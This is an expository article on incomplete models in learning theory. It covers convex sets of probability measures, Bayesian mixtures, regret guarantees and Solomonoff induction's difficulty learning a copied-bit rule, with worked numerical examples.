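# Incomplete models and partial hypotheses in reinforcement learning

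## Prediction and action without a correct model

A partial hypothesis constrains some features of an environment and leaves the others open. In the copied-bit sequence, for example, bits arrive in pairs, and the first bit of each pair can be anything, but the second repeats it. Someone who knows this rule can predict the second bit of each pair with certainty but has no basis for predicting the first. A complete model assigns a probability to every possible future, so it must assign probabilities to the first bits too. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) formalizes partial hypotheses as incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability measures, and shows how a learner can forecast with a whole collection of them. Later work, much of it by Kosoy, extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses actions and tries to collect reward.

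### Forecasting a sequence

In sequence prediction, a learner receives observations one at a time, such as bits or the daily weather, and forecasts each one before it arrives. A forecaster is a rule that turns the history so far into a probability forecast. The learner usually builds it from a hypothesis class, which is a collection of candidate descriptions of whatever produces the data. In the classical theory, every member of the class is a complete model.

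The usual penalty for a probability forecast is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry, and a forecast of 0 for an event that happens has infinite loss. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the total loss over many rounds is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

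A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions to which it gives probability $p$, the event occurs in about a fraction $p$ of them. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated with very little knowledge of what it predicts. Suppose that half of the first bits in a copied-bit sequence are ones. A forecast of 1/2 on every round is then calibrated in the long run, even though it ignores the copying rule. Log loss reveals this failure: the constant forecast has a loss of 0.69 on every bit, while a forecaster that used the rule would have zero loss on the copies.

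### Acting in an environment

In reinforcement learning, the learner picks an action at each step, receives an observation, and earns a reward that depends on both. A policy is the learner's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions given the history. The environment is the rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation given the history and the action. A complete model must therefore give a probability to every possible future for every policy the learner might follow. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know, so the bird must sometimes try levers that look poor to find out whether they are.

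Regret is how much worse the learner does than a stated benchmark. If the best lever yields 60 seeds on average in 100 steps and the bird's policy yields 52, the regret is 8. Theorists look for learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps (sublinear regret), because the average shortfall per step then shrinks to zero. In forecasting, the benchmark is usually the best single hypothesis in the class.

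Actions can do damage that later learning cannot repair. In one of the environments that Gelb describes, a first step to the left leads to permanent heaven and a first step to the right leads to permanent hell. A second environment swaps the directions. A learner that gives the first environment probability 0.4 and the second 0.6 will go right, and if it is in the first environment, it will suffer the maximum loss forever. Learning theorists call such an inescapable state a trap. No policy does well in both environments, even though the learner's hypothesis class contains the true environment, so guarantees for action, unlike those for plain forecasting, need an assumption that rules out traps.

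### Bayesian mixing

The classical way to learn from a hypothesis class is to average over it. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and forecasts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

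A mixture of two hypotheses, which *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) also uses in a proof, shows how forecasts change with the data. One hypothesis is a fair coin and the other is a source that produces only ones. With a weight of 1/2 on each, the mixture's first forecast for a 1 is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. If a 1 arrives, the weight of the all-ones hypothesis rises to 2/3 and the forecast to 0.83. After three ones the weight is 8/9 and the forecast 0.94, and after ten the forecast is 0.9995. A single 0 at any point permanently reduces the weight of the all-ones hypothesis to zero, so the fair coin holds all the weight and the forecast stays at 1/2.

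### The realizable guarantee

In the realizable setting, the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses, and the learner's forecasts are guaranteed to converge to those that a learner who knew the truth would make. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) gives a version of a theorem by Ray Solomonoff that quantifies this convergence. The expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, over all outcomes and all rounds, is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the true hypothesis.

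For the two-hypothesis class this is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, over an infinite sequence, so on average the forecast probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35 rounds. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, the total would rise only to 13.8. The merging-of-opinions theorem extends convergence from the next observation to the entire future. Kosoy treats this as an advantage of Bayesian inference, because once the forecaster is close enough to the true measure, its forecasts are reliable at any range.

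Hutter shows that if the class contains a close approximation to the true source, but not the source itself, a version of the bound still holds as long as the divergence between the two, summed over all rounds, stays below some constant. This condition is demanding because small differences add up. A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.51 differs from a fair coin by only about 0.0002 units of relative entropy per flip, but the total passes 2 after ten thousand flips and keeps growing. Another approach is to accept regret that grows in proportion to the distance between the environment and the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that results of this type typically require a good approximation in every state of the environment at once, whereas realistic approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others.

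### The unrealizable guarantee

In the unrealizable setting, the hypothesis class need not contain the truth. For every sequence, however it is generated, the forecaster is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class.

For log loss the Bayesian mixture already has this property, and the proof takes a line. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any single term, $w_\nu$ times the probability under hypothesis $\nu$. Taking minus logarithms of both sides gives

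$$\text{loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of } \nu + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

for every hypothesis, every sequence and every length. Methods that combine expert advice have regret bounds of a similar kind for other losses.

The guarantee is relative to the best hypothesis in the class, which may still predict badly. Suppose the two-hypothesis mixture sees the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0 and then ones forever. After the 0, it forecasts 1/2 on every round, and its loss is 0.69 each time even though the next bit is easy to predict. The inequality still holds because the fair coin has the same loss on those rounds and the all-ones hypothesis has an infinite loss. A hypothesis such as "ones, with a rare exception" would make the bound tighter, but the class doesn't contain one.

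Since the guarantee covers every sequence, it also covers sequences designed to defeat the learner. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the losses in advance, from an adaptive adversary, which can choose each day's losses based on the learner's earlier actions. Appel and Kosoy give the realistic example of an AI system that manages a portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

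An adaptive adversary changes what a learner has to do. As *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes, a deterministic learner that must pick one action per round cannot achieve sublinear regret against it. Two actions are enough to see why. The adversary works out the learner's next choice from the history, gives that action a loss of 1 and gives the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$, while the better of the two actions has lost at most $T/2$. Learners in this setting therefore randomize. (The log-loss inequality needs no randomness, because a probability forecast is already a hedge.)

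Regret also becomes harder to interpret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret has a simple meaning against an oblivious adversary, where it measures how much better the learner would have done by playing the best fixed action throughout. Against an adaptive adversary, regret is still calculated as if the losses were fixed, although the learner would have met different losses if it had played differently.

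### Between the two settings

Kosoy wants something in between and objects to both sides. Her objection to the realizable setting is computational. A forecaster that works with a class of hypotheses always needs more computation than any one of them, so an environment that matches one of the hypotheses must be simpler than the learner, but the physical world is not simpler than a learner inside it. Appel and Kosoy add that an exact description of the world as a system of states and transitions would need an astronomically large number of states.

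The difficulty is greatest when the environment contains the learner itself or other learners. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. She compared this to a paradox of self-reference in which nobody can reliably tell you what you will do, because you might hear the prediction and do the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a circular problem with two learners. Enlarging one agent's hypothesis class to include the other agent changes the first agent's best policy, which may then fall outside the second agent's class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it. Researchers have solved versions of this problem, but only with special constructions.

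Hutter offers a serious reply to the computational complaint. He observes that the class can include every distribution that a computer could approximate in a suitable sense, and he argues that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Supposing that such a class contains the truth is therefore a very weak assumption. However, Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the conditional probabilities of the optimal predictor for this class are in general only limit computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right value, but there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. Hutter's reply thus works for an ideal forecaster that nobody can run. Kosoy's complaint still applies to any forecaster that runs on a real computer, because such a forecaster is limited to hypotheses that require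 less computation than it does.

Kosoy's complaint about the unrealizable setting is that guarantees holding for every sequence usually cover only short-term forecasts, because long-term forecasts give the learner too little data. Someone who forecasts the weather ten years ahead waits a decade for the first correction, while someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather gets one every day. The situation was worse for reinforcement learning, where Diffractor (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, reported few results at all without realizability. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result Diffractor found assumed that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy told Filan that this assumption is too strong for realistic cases.

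A learner in the middle position needs a way to leave some things unspecified. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no probabilities are assigned. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion without trusting any assumption about the driver. Physics and the car's design limit its acceleration, and therefore where it can be a moment from now, but within those limits its position depends on the driver. Kosoy argues that probabilities for the driver's choices have no clear meaning when the process keeps changing, and that they can be much harder to learn than the set of possible outcomes.

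Kosoy proposes a setting, which she calls partially realizable, where the environment must satisfy at least one hypothesis in the learner's class. An adversary can control whatever that hypothesis doesn't specify, and can react to the learner's forecasts. In the copied-bit sequence, the adversary picks each first bit after seeing the learner's forecast, but must still copy it. For a learner that acts, Diffractor states the corresponding aim as behaving well while assuming only that the environment has some easily computed properties worth exploiting. The question is what such a learner can guarantee about its forecasts and rewards when it can describe only part of its environment.

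## What an incomplete model is

The previous section left open what it means for an environment to satisfy a hypothesis that specifies only part of it. Kosoy answers in terms of probability measures. A probability measure over observation sequences assigns a probability to every event about the sequence, such as "the first three bits are 101" or "the ones never stop". An incomplete model is a convex set of such measures, and an environment satisfies the model if the measure that generates its observations belongs to the set. (When the learner also acts, the set depends on what it does: in later work by Kosoy and Appel, a model gives each decision its own convex set.)

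There are four sequences of two bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a measure gives them probabilities that add up to 1. An earlier forum post on the idea, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, represents these measures as the points of a tetrahedron. At each corner, one sequence is certain, and at the centre all four have probability 1/4. If the second bit must copy the first, then 01 and 10 have probability 0, so the true measure lies on the edge that joins the corner for 00 to the corner for 11. The copying rule does not determine where on that edge it lies.

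### Convexity

A set of measures is convex if, whenever it contains $\mu$ and $\nu$, it also contains the mixture $p\mu + (1-p)\nu$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The mixture describes a process that picks $\mu$ with probability $p$ and $\nu$ otherwise, then generates the whole sequence from the chosen measure. Someone who cannot rule out either measure has no grounds for ruling out a random choice between them.

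Many useful constraints produce convex sets anyway. The probability of an event under a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the components, so if both components satisfy a bound, the mixture does too. The same holds for bounds on conditional probabilities. For example, the constraint that the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.2 after history $h$ can be written as $\mu(h1) \ge 0.2\,\mu(h)$. If two measures satisfy this inequality, so does any mixture of them.

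A convex set contains mixtures but is not itself a mixture. For example, the equal-weight Bayesian mixture of the fair coin and the all-ones source is a single measure. The convex set that these two hypotheses span contains this measure and the mixtures for all other weights, so the probability that the first bit is 1 can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Choosing a mixture means committing to odds between the two sources, which the set does not require.

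*A simple explanation of incomplete models* describes a magician who flips trick coins, and a friend, Joe, who can predict only the odd-numbered flips. Joe's knowledge can be represented by the set of all probability distributions that agree with him on the odd flips. Filling in 50:50 for the even flips would give a complete model, but it wouldn't express ignorance, because 50:50 is a definite forecast, and a bad one if the even flips always land heads.

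Probabilities and ignorance can also appear in the same model. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* defines the mixture of two sets $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ as the set of everything one can get by taking a member of each and mixing the two at fixed odds:

$$p\Phi + (1-p)\Psi = \{\,p\mu + (1-p)\nu : \mu \in \Phi,\ \nu \in \Psi\,\}.$$

If a coin is fair with probability 1/2 and otherwise controlled by a stranger, the probability of heads is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q$, where the stranger can choose any $q$ from 0 to 1. This probability therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Kosoy describes an incomplete model as this kind of hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty.

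### Examples

The model for the copied-bit sequence allows the first bits to be produced in any way, including by coin flips, the binary digits of π, or an adversary who has seen every forecast so far. Such an adversary still corresponds to a measure, because each forecast is a function of the history. The model excludes any measure that gives positive probability to a pair of unequal bits, which rules out independent fair flips and even a copying machine that errs once in a thousand pairs. A weaker rule, that each copy is correct with probability at least 0.99 given the past, would admit the machine. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* expresses the hope that a learner could quickly pick up a simple model like this one and use it in long-term plans, however complex the source of the first bits.

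In the copied-bit sequence, the past either fixes a bit completely or leaves it free. A model can also partly constrain a single observation. If the possible symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the model "the next symbol is odd" assigns no probability to 0 or 2 and allows any split between 1 and 3. Kosoy uses this example to show that incomplete models are more general than specialists, which are experts that predict on some rounds and abstain on others.

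Another of Kosoy's models has three possible outcomes and requires each to have probability at least 0.1 on every round. This floor describes a noisy sensor. Suppose that with probability 0.3 the sensor gives a uniformly random reading, and otherwise it reports the true state, which has an unknown distribution $(q_0, q_1, q_2)$. The probability of reading $i$ is then

$$p_i = 0.7\,q_i + 0.3 \times \tfrac13 = 0.7\,q_i + 0.1,$$

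which is at least 0.1 whatever the state does. Conversely, any probabilities that respect the floor come from some distribution over states, namely $q_i = (p_i - 0.1)/0.7$. The model permits probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 but forbids certainty about any reading. It also limits long runs: ten zeros in a row have probability at most $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. Unlike the copying rule, which a single unequal pair refutes, the floor is compatible with every finite sequence of readings, so data can only make it look implausible.

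*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this construction, which comes from robust statistics. It takes all mixtures $(1-\epsilon)L + \epsilon Q$, where $L$ is a fixed distribution and $Q$ can be any distribution. For the sensor, $L$ is uniform and $\epsilon$ is 0.7. A statistician who trusts $L$ as a good approximation would choose a much smaller $\epsilon$.

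A model can also put upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit. Suppose that, given any history, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A coin with bias 0.3 fits this model, and so does a source whose probability drifts within the range or is adjusted by an opponent on every round. A fair coin does not fit, because its probability of 1 is 0.5. With probability 1, the fraction of ones ends up between 0.2 and 0.4 in the long run, although it need not converge.

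When there are more than two outcomes, bounds on some of them imply bounds on others. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, three outcomes A, B and C have maximum probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. Each outcome has a minimum probability of 0, because the other two could have all the probability. But B and C together must have probability at least 0.5, because A has at most 0.5. The smallest and largest values that the measures in a set give to an event are called its lower and upper probabilities. A convex set of measures that also contains its limits is called a credal set.

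The last example is closer to ordinary machine learning. A learner sees an image, then its label, then another image, and so on. The labels follow a rule, but the learner does not know where the images come from. An incomplete model can specify the rule without specifying the source of the images. Under this model, the images could come from a camera, from a website whose contents change, or from someone who picks the images the learner finds hardest, but the labels must always follow the rule, even for images that almost never appear. The rule may be probabilistic, for example if the label is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

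Kosoy gives a general recipe that covers both the labels and the copied bits. The model specifies the distribution of the observation given the history at some chosen time steps and leaves all other steps free. The distribution must vary continuously with the history. This always holds when there are finitely many possible observations, but it can fail for measurements such as temperature. For example, a label can't jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 20 degrees, but its probability of being 1 can climb steeply and continuously around 20 degrees.

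### Several true models at once

Suppose the first bits of a copied-bit sequence are fair coin flips. The environment then satisfies both the copying model and a model in which each first bit is fair given the past and the second bits are unconstrained. Kosoy points out that two distinct complete models cannot both be true of an environment, because each consists of a single measure and the environment has only one.

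The measures that satisfy both incomplete models are the intersection of two convex sets, which is also convex. Here the intersection is a single measure, under which the first bits are fair and the second bits copy them. A learner's hypothesis class doesn't need to include this combination, because Kosoy's convergence theorem guarantees forecasts that approach every model in the class that the environment satisfies.

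Partial hypotheses can make the class much smaller. In the magician example, you know only that one of ten friends understands the trick for the odd flips and one, perhaps someone else, understands the trick for the even flips. A class of complete models needs 100 hypotheses, one for every pairing of an odd-flip expert with an even-flip expert. With partial hypotheses, 20 are enough, one for each friend on the odd flips and one for each friend on the even flips.

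### Extreme cases and sets that are not convex

The set of all measures is convex, and every environment satisfies it, so knowing that it is true is of no use. A set with a single member is also convex, since mixing a measure with itself changes nothing, and is a complete model. Kosoy's definition therefore includes the hypotheses of the classical theory. Combining two models that contradict each other, such as "the next symbol is odd" and "the next symbol is even", gives the empty set, which no environment satisfies.

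Some natural claims do not correspond to convex sets. One is that the bits are independent flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. In an equal mixture of two such coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.5, and the first two bits are both 1 with probability $\tfrac12(0.04) + \tfrac12(0.64) = 0.34$. If the first bit is 1, the second is also 1 with probability 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. Under independence this probability would still be 0.5, so the mixture lies outside the set.

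Replacing the set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, turns the claim into an incomplete model. The hull consists of every process that draws a bias at random, from any distribution, and then flips a coin with that bias forever. Bruno de Finetti proved that these processes (including limits) are exactly the ones in which order does not affect probability, so that 0011 is as probable as 1010. The incomplete model therefore still implies that order is irrelevant, but no longer that the flips are independent.

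Kosoy remarks that replacing a set of measures with its hull makes no difference to her convergence theorem. It makes no difference to worst-case decisions either, because an expected value under a mixture is an average of the expected values under its components and so cannot be lower than all of them. But this also means that the theory cannot use any information lost by taking the hull, which can be everything the hypothesis claims. Suppose the hypothesis is that the bits are independent and each has its own unknown bias. Every fixed sequence of bits satisfies this, with biases of 0 and 1, and mixtures of fixed sequences produce every possible measure. The hull is therefore the set of all measures, so the hypothesis rules nothing out when treated as an incomplete model.

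### Conditioning on observations

A forecaster needs to know what a model implies about the future given the observations so far. For a single measure $\mu$ and a history $y$, this is the conditional measure $\mu(\cdot \mid y)$. For a set of measures, the obvious approach is to condition each member separately and collect the results. In the copied-bit sequence, for example, if the latest observation is a 1 that starts a pair, the next bit is 1 under every conditional measure, and the bit after that is unconstrained.

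This approach is harder to apply when observations are continuous. If the observations are exact temperatures, any particular history typically has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Mathematicians can still define conditional measures, but only up to a set of histories with total probability 0, and this set may differ between members of the model.

Kosoy therefore asks for something weaker, which she calls a regular upper bound. It is a rule $N$ that assigns to each history $y$ a set of measures $N(y)$, subject to three conditions:

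- **Closed graph.** If histories $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ approach $y$, and measures taken from $N(y_1), N(y_2), \ldots$ approach some measure, then that limit belongs to $N(y)$.
- **Convexity.** Each $N(y)$ is convex.
- **Coverage.** For every $\mu$ in the model, $N(y)$ contains the conditional measure $\mu(\cdot \mid y)$, except perhaps for histories that together have probability 0 under $\mu$.

Coverage prevents $N(y)$ from being too small, but no condition limits how large it can be. Kosoy notes that a rule assigning the set of all measures to every history meets all three conditions. A set that is too large is safe but uninformative, since her theorem concerns forecasts that approach $N(y)$, and every forecast is already in the set of all measures. A set that is too small would be worse because it could exclude the true conditional measure.

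When the model is convex and there are finitely many histories of each length, there is a unique smallest regular upper bound, and it is the obvious one:

$$N(y) = \overline{\{\,\mu(\cdot \mid y) : \mu \in M,\ \mu(y) > 0\,\}}.$$

The bar means that the set also includes its limits. A smallest bound exists because, in the finite case, the intersection of any collection of regular upper bounds is itself a regular upper bound. It is less obvious that conditioning preserves convexity, because observations change the weights in a mixture. If a mixture starts with weight $p$ on $\mu_1$ and $1-p$ on $\mu_2$, then after $y$ the weight on $\mu_1$ is

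$$q = \frac{p\,\mu_1(y)}{p\,\mu_1(y) + (1-p)\,\mu_2(y)}.$$

As $p$ runs from 0 to 1, so does $q$. Any mixture of two conditional measures is therefore the conditional of some mixture in the original model. For example, if two coins land 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the first has an initial weight of 0.2, observing a 1 raises that weight to 0.5, which gives an even mixture.

The copied-bit sequence shows how a regular upper bound can be larger than necessary. Kosoy's recipe for models that specify only some time steps gives a bound that requires future observations to follow the rule, whether or not past ones did. After the forbidden history 01, this bound contains every measure that copies correctly from then on. The smallest bound is empty because no measure in the model gave 01 a positive probability. The difference is harmless because a history like 01 never arises if the model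 is true.

When observations are vectors of real numbers, Kosoy conditions on smaller and smaller balls around the observed history and takes the limits. This also produces a regular upper bound.

Conditioning can make an incomplete model less informative about the next observation. Suppose a model requires each of two bits to be 1 with probability 1/2 but doesn't restrict how they depend on each other. Before any observation, the second bit has probability 1/2 of being 1. After the first bit is observed, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the second bit might always equal the first or always differ from it.

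In the hull for a coin of unknown bias, conditioning never narrows the bounds. After 900 ones in 1,000 bits, the conditional set still contains the coin with bias 0.1, because that coin gave the data a tiny but positive probability and its bias is the same after any history. The lower and upper probabilities of another 1 are still 0 and 1. A Bayesian would shift weight towards the coins that fit the data, but the set assigns no weights to its members. To discover the bias, a learner therefore needs many narrower models in its class, such as one that puts the probability of the next 1 between 0.89 and 0.91. It can then learn by converging to the models that the environment satisfies.

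### Coarse-grained models and hidden variables

A coarse-grained model replaces each observation with a summary and gives probabilities for the summaries. If the symbols are 0 to 3, for example, it might record only whether a symbol is odd, and forecast "odd" with probability 0.7 on every round. This is a complete model of the summaries but an incomplete model of the symbols, since it contains every measure with those probabilities for odd and even. The copying rule also has this form if the summary records whether the two bits of each pair match. The noisy-sensor model does not, because it allows the probability of a reading of 0 to be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, and leaves a similar uncertainty in the probability of any summary that distinguishes some readings from others. Incomplete models therefore include coarse-grained ones, but they can also leave every feature of the observations without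 an exact probability.

A hidden-variable model is complete because it gives a probability for every sequence of observations. It assumes that the observations depend on something unseen, such as the bias of a coin, assigns probabilities to the possible values, and averages over them. For example, if every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next bit is a one after 900 ones in 1,000 bits is about 0.90, whereas the hull without a prior gave bounds of 0 and 1.

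*Attacking the grain of truth problem* illustrates the contrast with computer programs. A program that generates observations may keep an internal state that the learner never sees. According to the post, this doesn't enlarge the class of computable environments, although it can matter when the program's resources are limited. To obtain incomplete models, the post lets the program consult an oracle in addition to using fair random bits. It describes the oracle's answers as "Knightian coin flips" because they have no assumed distribution. Each possible oracle yields one measure, and the incomplete model contains all mixtures of these measures. A program for the copied-bit sequence would ask the oracle for the first bit of each pair and print it twice.

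## How a Bayesian mixture can miss a rule that always holds

A Bayesian mixture can miss a rule that always holds, even when the partial hypothesis stating that rule is added in the obvious way, by filling in whatever it leaves open to make a complete model. The small calculation that follows shows this for the copied-bit sequence, where the natural choice is to model each first bit as a fair coin flip.

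Suppose a mixture contains two complete models with equal weights. In the copying model, each first bit is a fair coin flip and each second bit copies it. In the constant model, each first bit is 1 and each second bit is a fair coin flip. The actual sequence consists only of ones, so the copying rule always holds. The copying model gives the opening 1 a probability of 1/2 and the constant model gives it a probability of 1, so after this observation their weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The mixture's forecast that the next bit is also a 1 is therefore

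$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23.$$

When that 1 arrives, the weights return to 1/2 each, because the copying model gave it a probability of 1 and the constant model gave it 1/2. Every later pair repeats the cycle, so after a million correct copies, the mixture still gives the next copy a probability of 2/3. If the copying model instead starts with weight $w$, the mixture gives every copy a probability of $1/(2-w)$, which is about 0.91 even when $w = 0.9$.

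The mixture's guarantee for arbitrary sequences still holds. Each model has a log loss of 0.693 per pair. The copying model's loss is all on the first bit, and the constant model's is all on the copy. The mixture also loses 0.693 per pair, with 0.288 on the first bit and 0.405 on the copy. But the guarantee limits only the total loss, so good forecasts of the first bits can offset bad forecasts of the copies.

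The copying model fails to gain weight because of its forecasts for the first bits. Someone who knows only the copying rule has no reason to describe those bits, but a complete model must assign them probabilities, so its forecasts there are arbitrary. Bayes' rule still penalizes the model for them as heavily as for any others.

The outcome is worse when the rule covers a smaller share of the data. Suppose the bits come in threes, only the third bit copies its predecessor, and the sequence is all ones. The copying model treats the first two bits in each group as coin flips, while the constant model predicts both correctly and treats only the third as a coin flip. Each group therefore doubles the odds in favour of the constant model. After five groups, the mixture's forecast for the next copied bit is 0.504, and it continues to fall towards 1/2, the constant model's forecast.

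Real classification problems have this structure. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) imagine a learner that must tell black-and-white films from colour films, given the video files. The classifier should be fairly simple, but any realistic distribution over films might be very complex. Predicting the label correctly reduces a model's loss by at most one bit per film compared with guessing, whereas the losses of two models of the video data could easily differ by thousands of bits on a single file. The weights in a mixture of complete models would therefore mostly reflect how well each model predicts the video.

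### Solomonoff induction and the selected-bits problem

A larger class would fix the all-ones example, since a model in which every bit is 1 would quickly take over. Solomonoff induction carries this remedy as far as it can go by using a class that includes every computable probability measure. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer as its program. The universal probability $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

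$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum covers the minimal programs whose output starts with $x$. Equivalently, $M$ is a Bayesian mixture in which a hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of its shortest description. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description therefore has a weight of about one in a million.

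If a program of $k$ bits computes the whole sequence, the probabilities this predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. The predictor also works on a copied-bit sequence whose first bits are fair coin flips, because the copying model is then computable and describes the source correctly. The predictor can fail only when the first bits are not typical of any computable distribution, for example because an adversary picks them in response to the forecasts.

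*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) listed this case as unsolved. Hutter remarked that any child would soon notice the copying and predict the second bits perfectly, however complicated the first bits were, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would. The usual convergence theorem doesn't apply because the true source is outside the class. The loss inequality does apply, but as the small example showed, it doesn't determine how the loss is divided between the first and second bits.

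### What the ordinary and normalized predictors learn

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found that the answer depends on whether the predictor is normalized, a technical detail that rarely matters elsewhere. Some programs print a few bits and then halt or loop forever. As a result, $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is smaller than $M(x)$, and the difference is the probability that the output stops after $x$. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. The ordinary predictor gives bit $b$ probability $M(xb)/M(x)$, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The normalized predictor divides by $M(x0) + M(x1)$ instead, which removes the possibility that the output stops.

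Lattimore and colleagues construct a copied-bit sequence on which the ordinary predictor never becomes confident. The construction has three steps.

1. Choose a number $n$ and build a string $z$ bit by bit, using a procedure that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation shows that $M(zb)$ exceeds $2^{-n}$ for some bit $b$, add the opposite bit to $z$. Each addition gives up at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process must stop adding bits at some point. Both continuations of the final $z$ then have probability at most $2^{-n}$. But a short program that contains little more than the number $n$ can run the same procedure and print $z$, so $M(z)$ itself is much larger. After $z$, the ordinary predictor therefore gives a high probability to the sequence ending. If one ignores constants, the probability that another bit follows is already below one in a thousand for $n = 20$.

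2. Join such strings end to end, with $n$ growing fast enough that the earlier strings make no difference. In the resulting infinite sequence, there are moments when the predictor is almost certain that no more bits will come, and these moments never stop occurring.

3. Write every bit twice. The new sequence obeys the copying rule. Any program that printed the old sequence up to some point and then stopped has a counterpart that prints the doubled sequence and stops just before the last copy. At infinitely many copies, the forecast for the correct bit therefore stays below some fixed level less than 1.

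This failure is milder than it sounds because the missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues also note that the probability forecast for the correct copy never falls below some positive constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the failure depends on how one defines $M$, and they think it occurs for some universal semimeasures but not all.

The normalized predictor does learn the rule. Suppose a computable function reads the history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the probabilities that the normalized predictor gives to those bits converge to 1, whatever the other bits are. To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues take each program that would break the rule and halt it at its first violation, which turns it into a program that prints a single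 finite string. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of halting programs for the string so far becomes negligible compared with $M$, so the normalized probability of the wrong bit converges to 0.

That last fact about halting programs came from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they could not find a public proof. They prove convergence in a different way that also gives rates. For a rule that a $k$-bit program can check, the squared probabilities given to the wrong bit sum to at most a constant times $k^4 4^k$. This bound is finite, but for a 100-bit rule it is about $10^{68}$ times that constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible.

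The sum of the errors themselves can grow without bound, even for a rule as simple as "every second bit is 0". Over $N$ bits, it can reach the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. This rules out the bound that Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, which was at most proportional to the length of the rule's description. For a fixed rule, however, the sum grows slowly, at most on the order of $(\log N)^2(\log\log N)^2$.

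Labelling rules are easier to learn. Suppose the sequence alternates between arbitrary inputs and one-bit labels, and a $k$-bit program computes the labels within some fixed, computable time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of squared errors is then at most a constant times $k^3(\log k)^4$. All candidate labelling rules predict at the same points, so a learner can follow the majority of the rules that fit the data so far, and each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of them. Their proof adapts this majority vote to the universal predictor. Such a simple vote is not possible when the rules predict at different points.

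Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider a predictor that assigns probabilities to the labels given the inputs, but none to the inputs. Its total unsquared error is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. In the small example, this works because only the copies count, so each pair of ones doubles the odds in favour of the copying model. After ten pairs, the forecast for the next copy is 0.9995. This remedy requires everyone to agree in advance on which bits are inputs, whereas specialists can each abstain on different occasions.

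### A rival that borrows the predictor's forecasts

Another way to remove the penalty is to fill the gaps in a partial hypothesis with $M$'s own forecasts instead of coin flips. Consider a second predictor that gives probability 1 to every correct copy and uses $M$'s forecast for every first bit. The two would have identical losses on the first bits, so their total losses could differ only because of the copies. If the second predictor belonged to the hypothesis class, the loss inequality would limit that difference, and $M$ would have to learn the rule.

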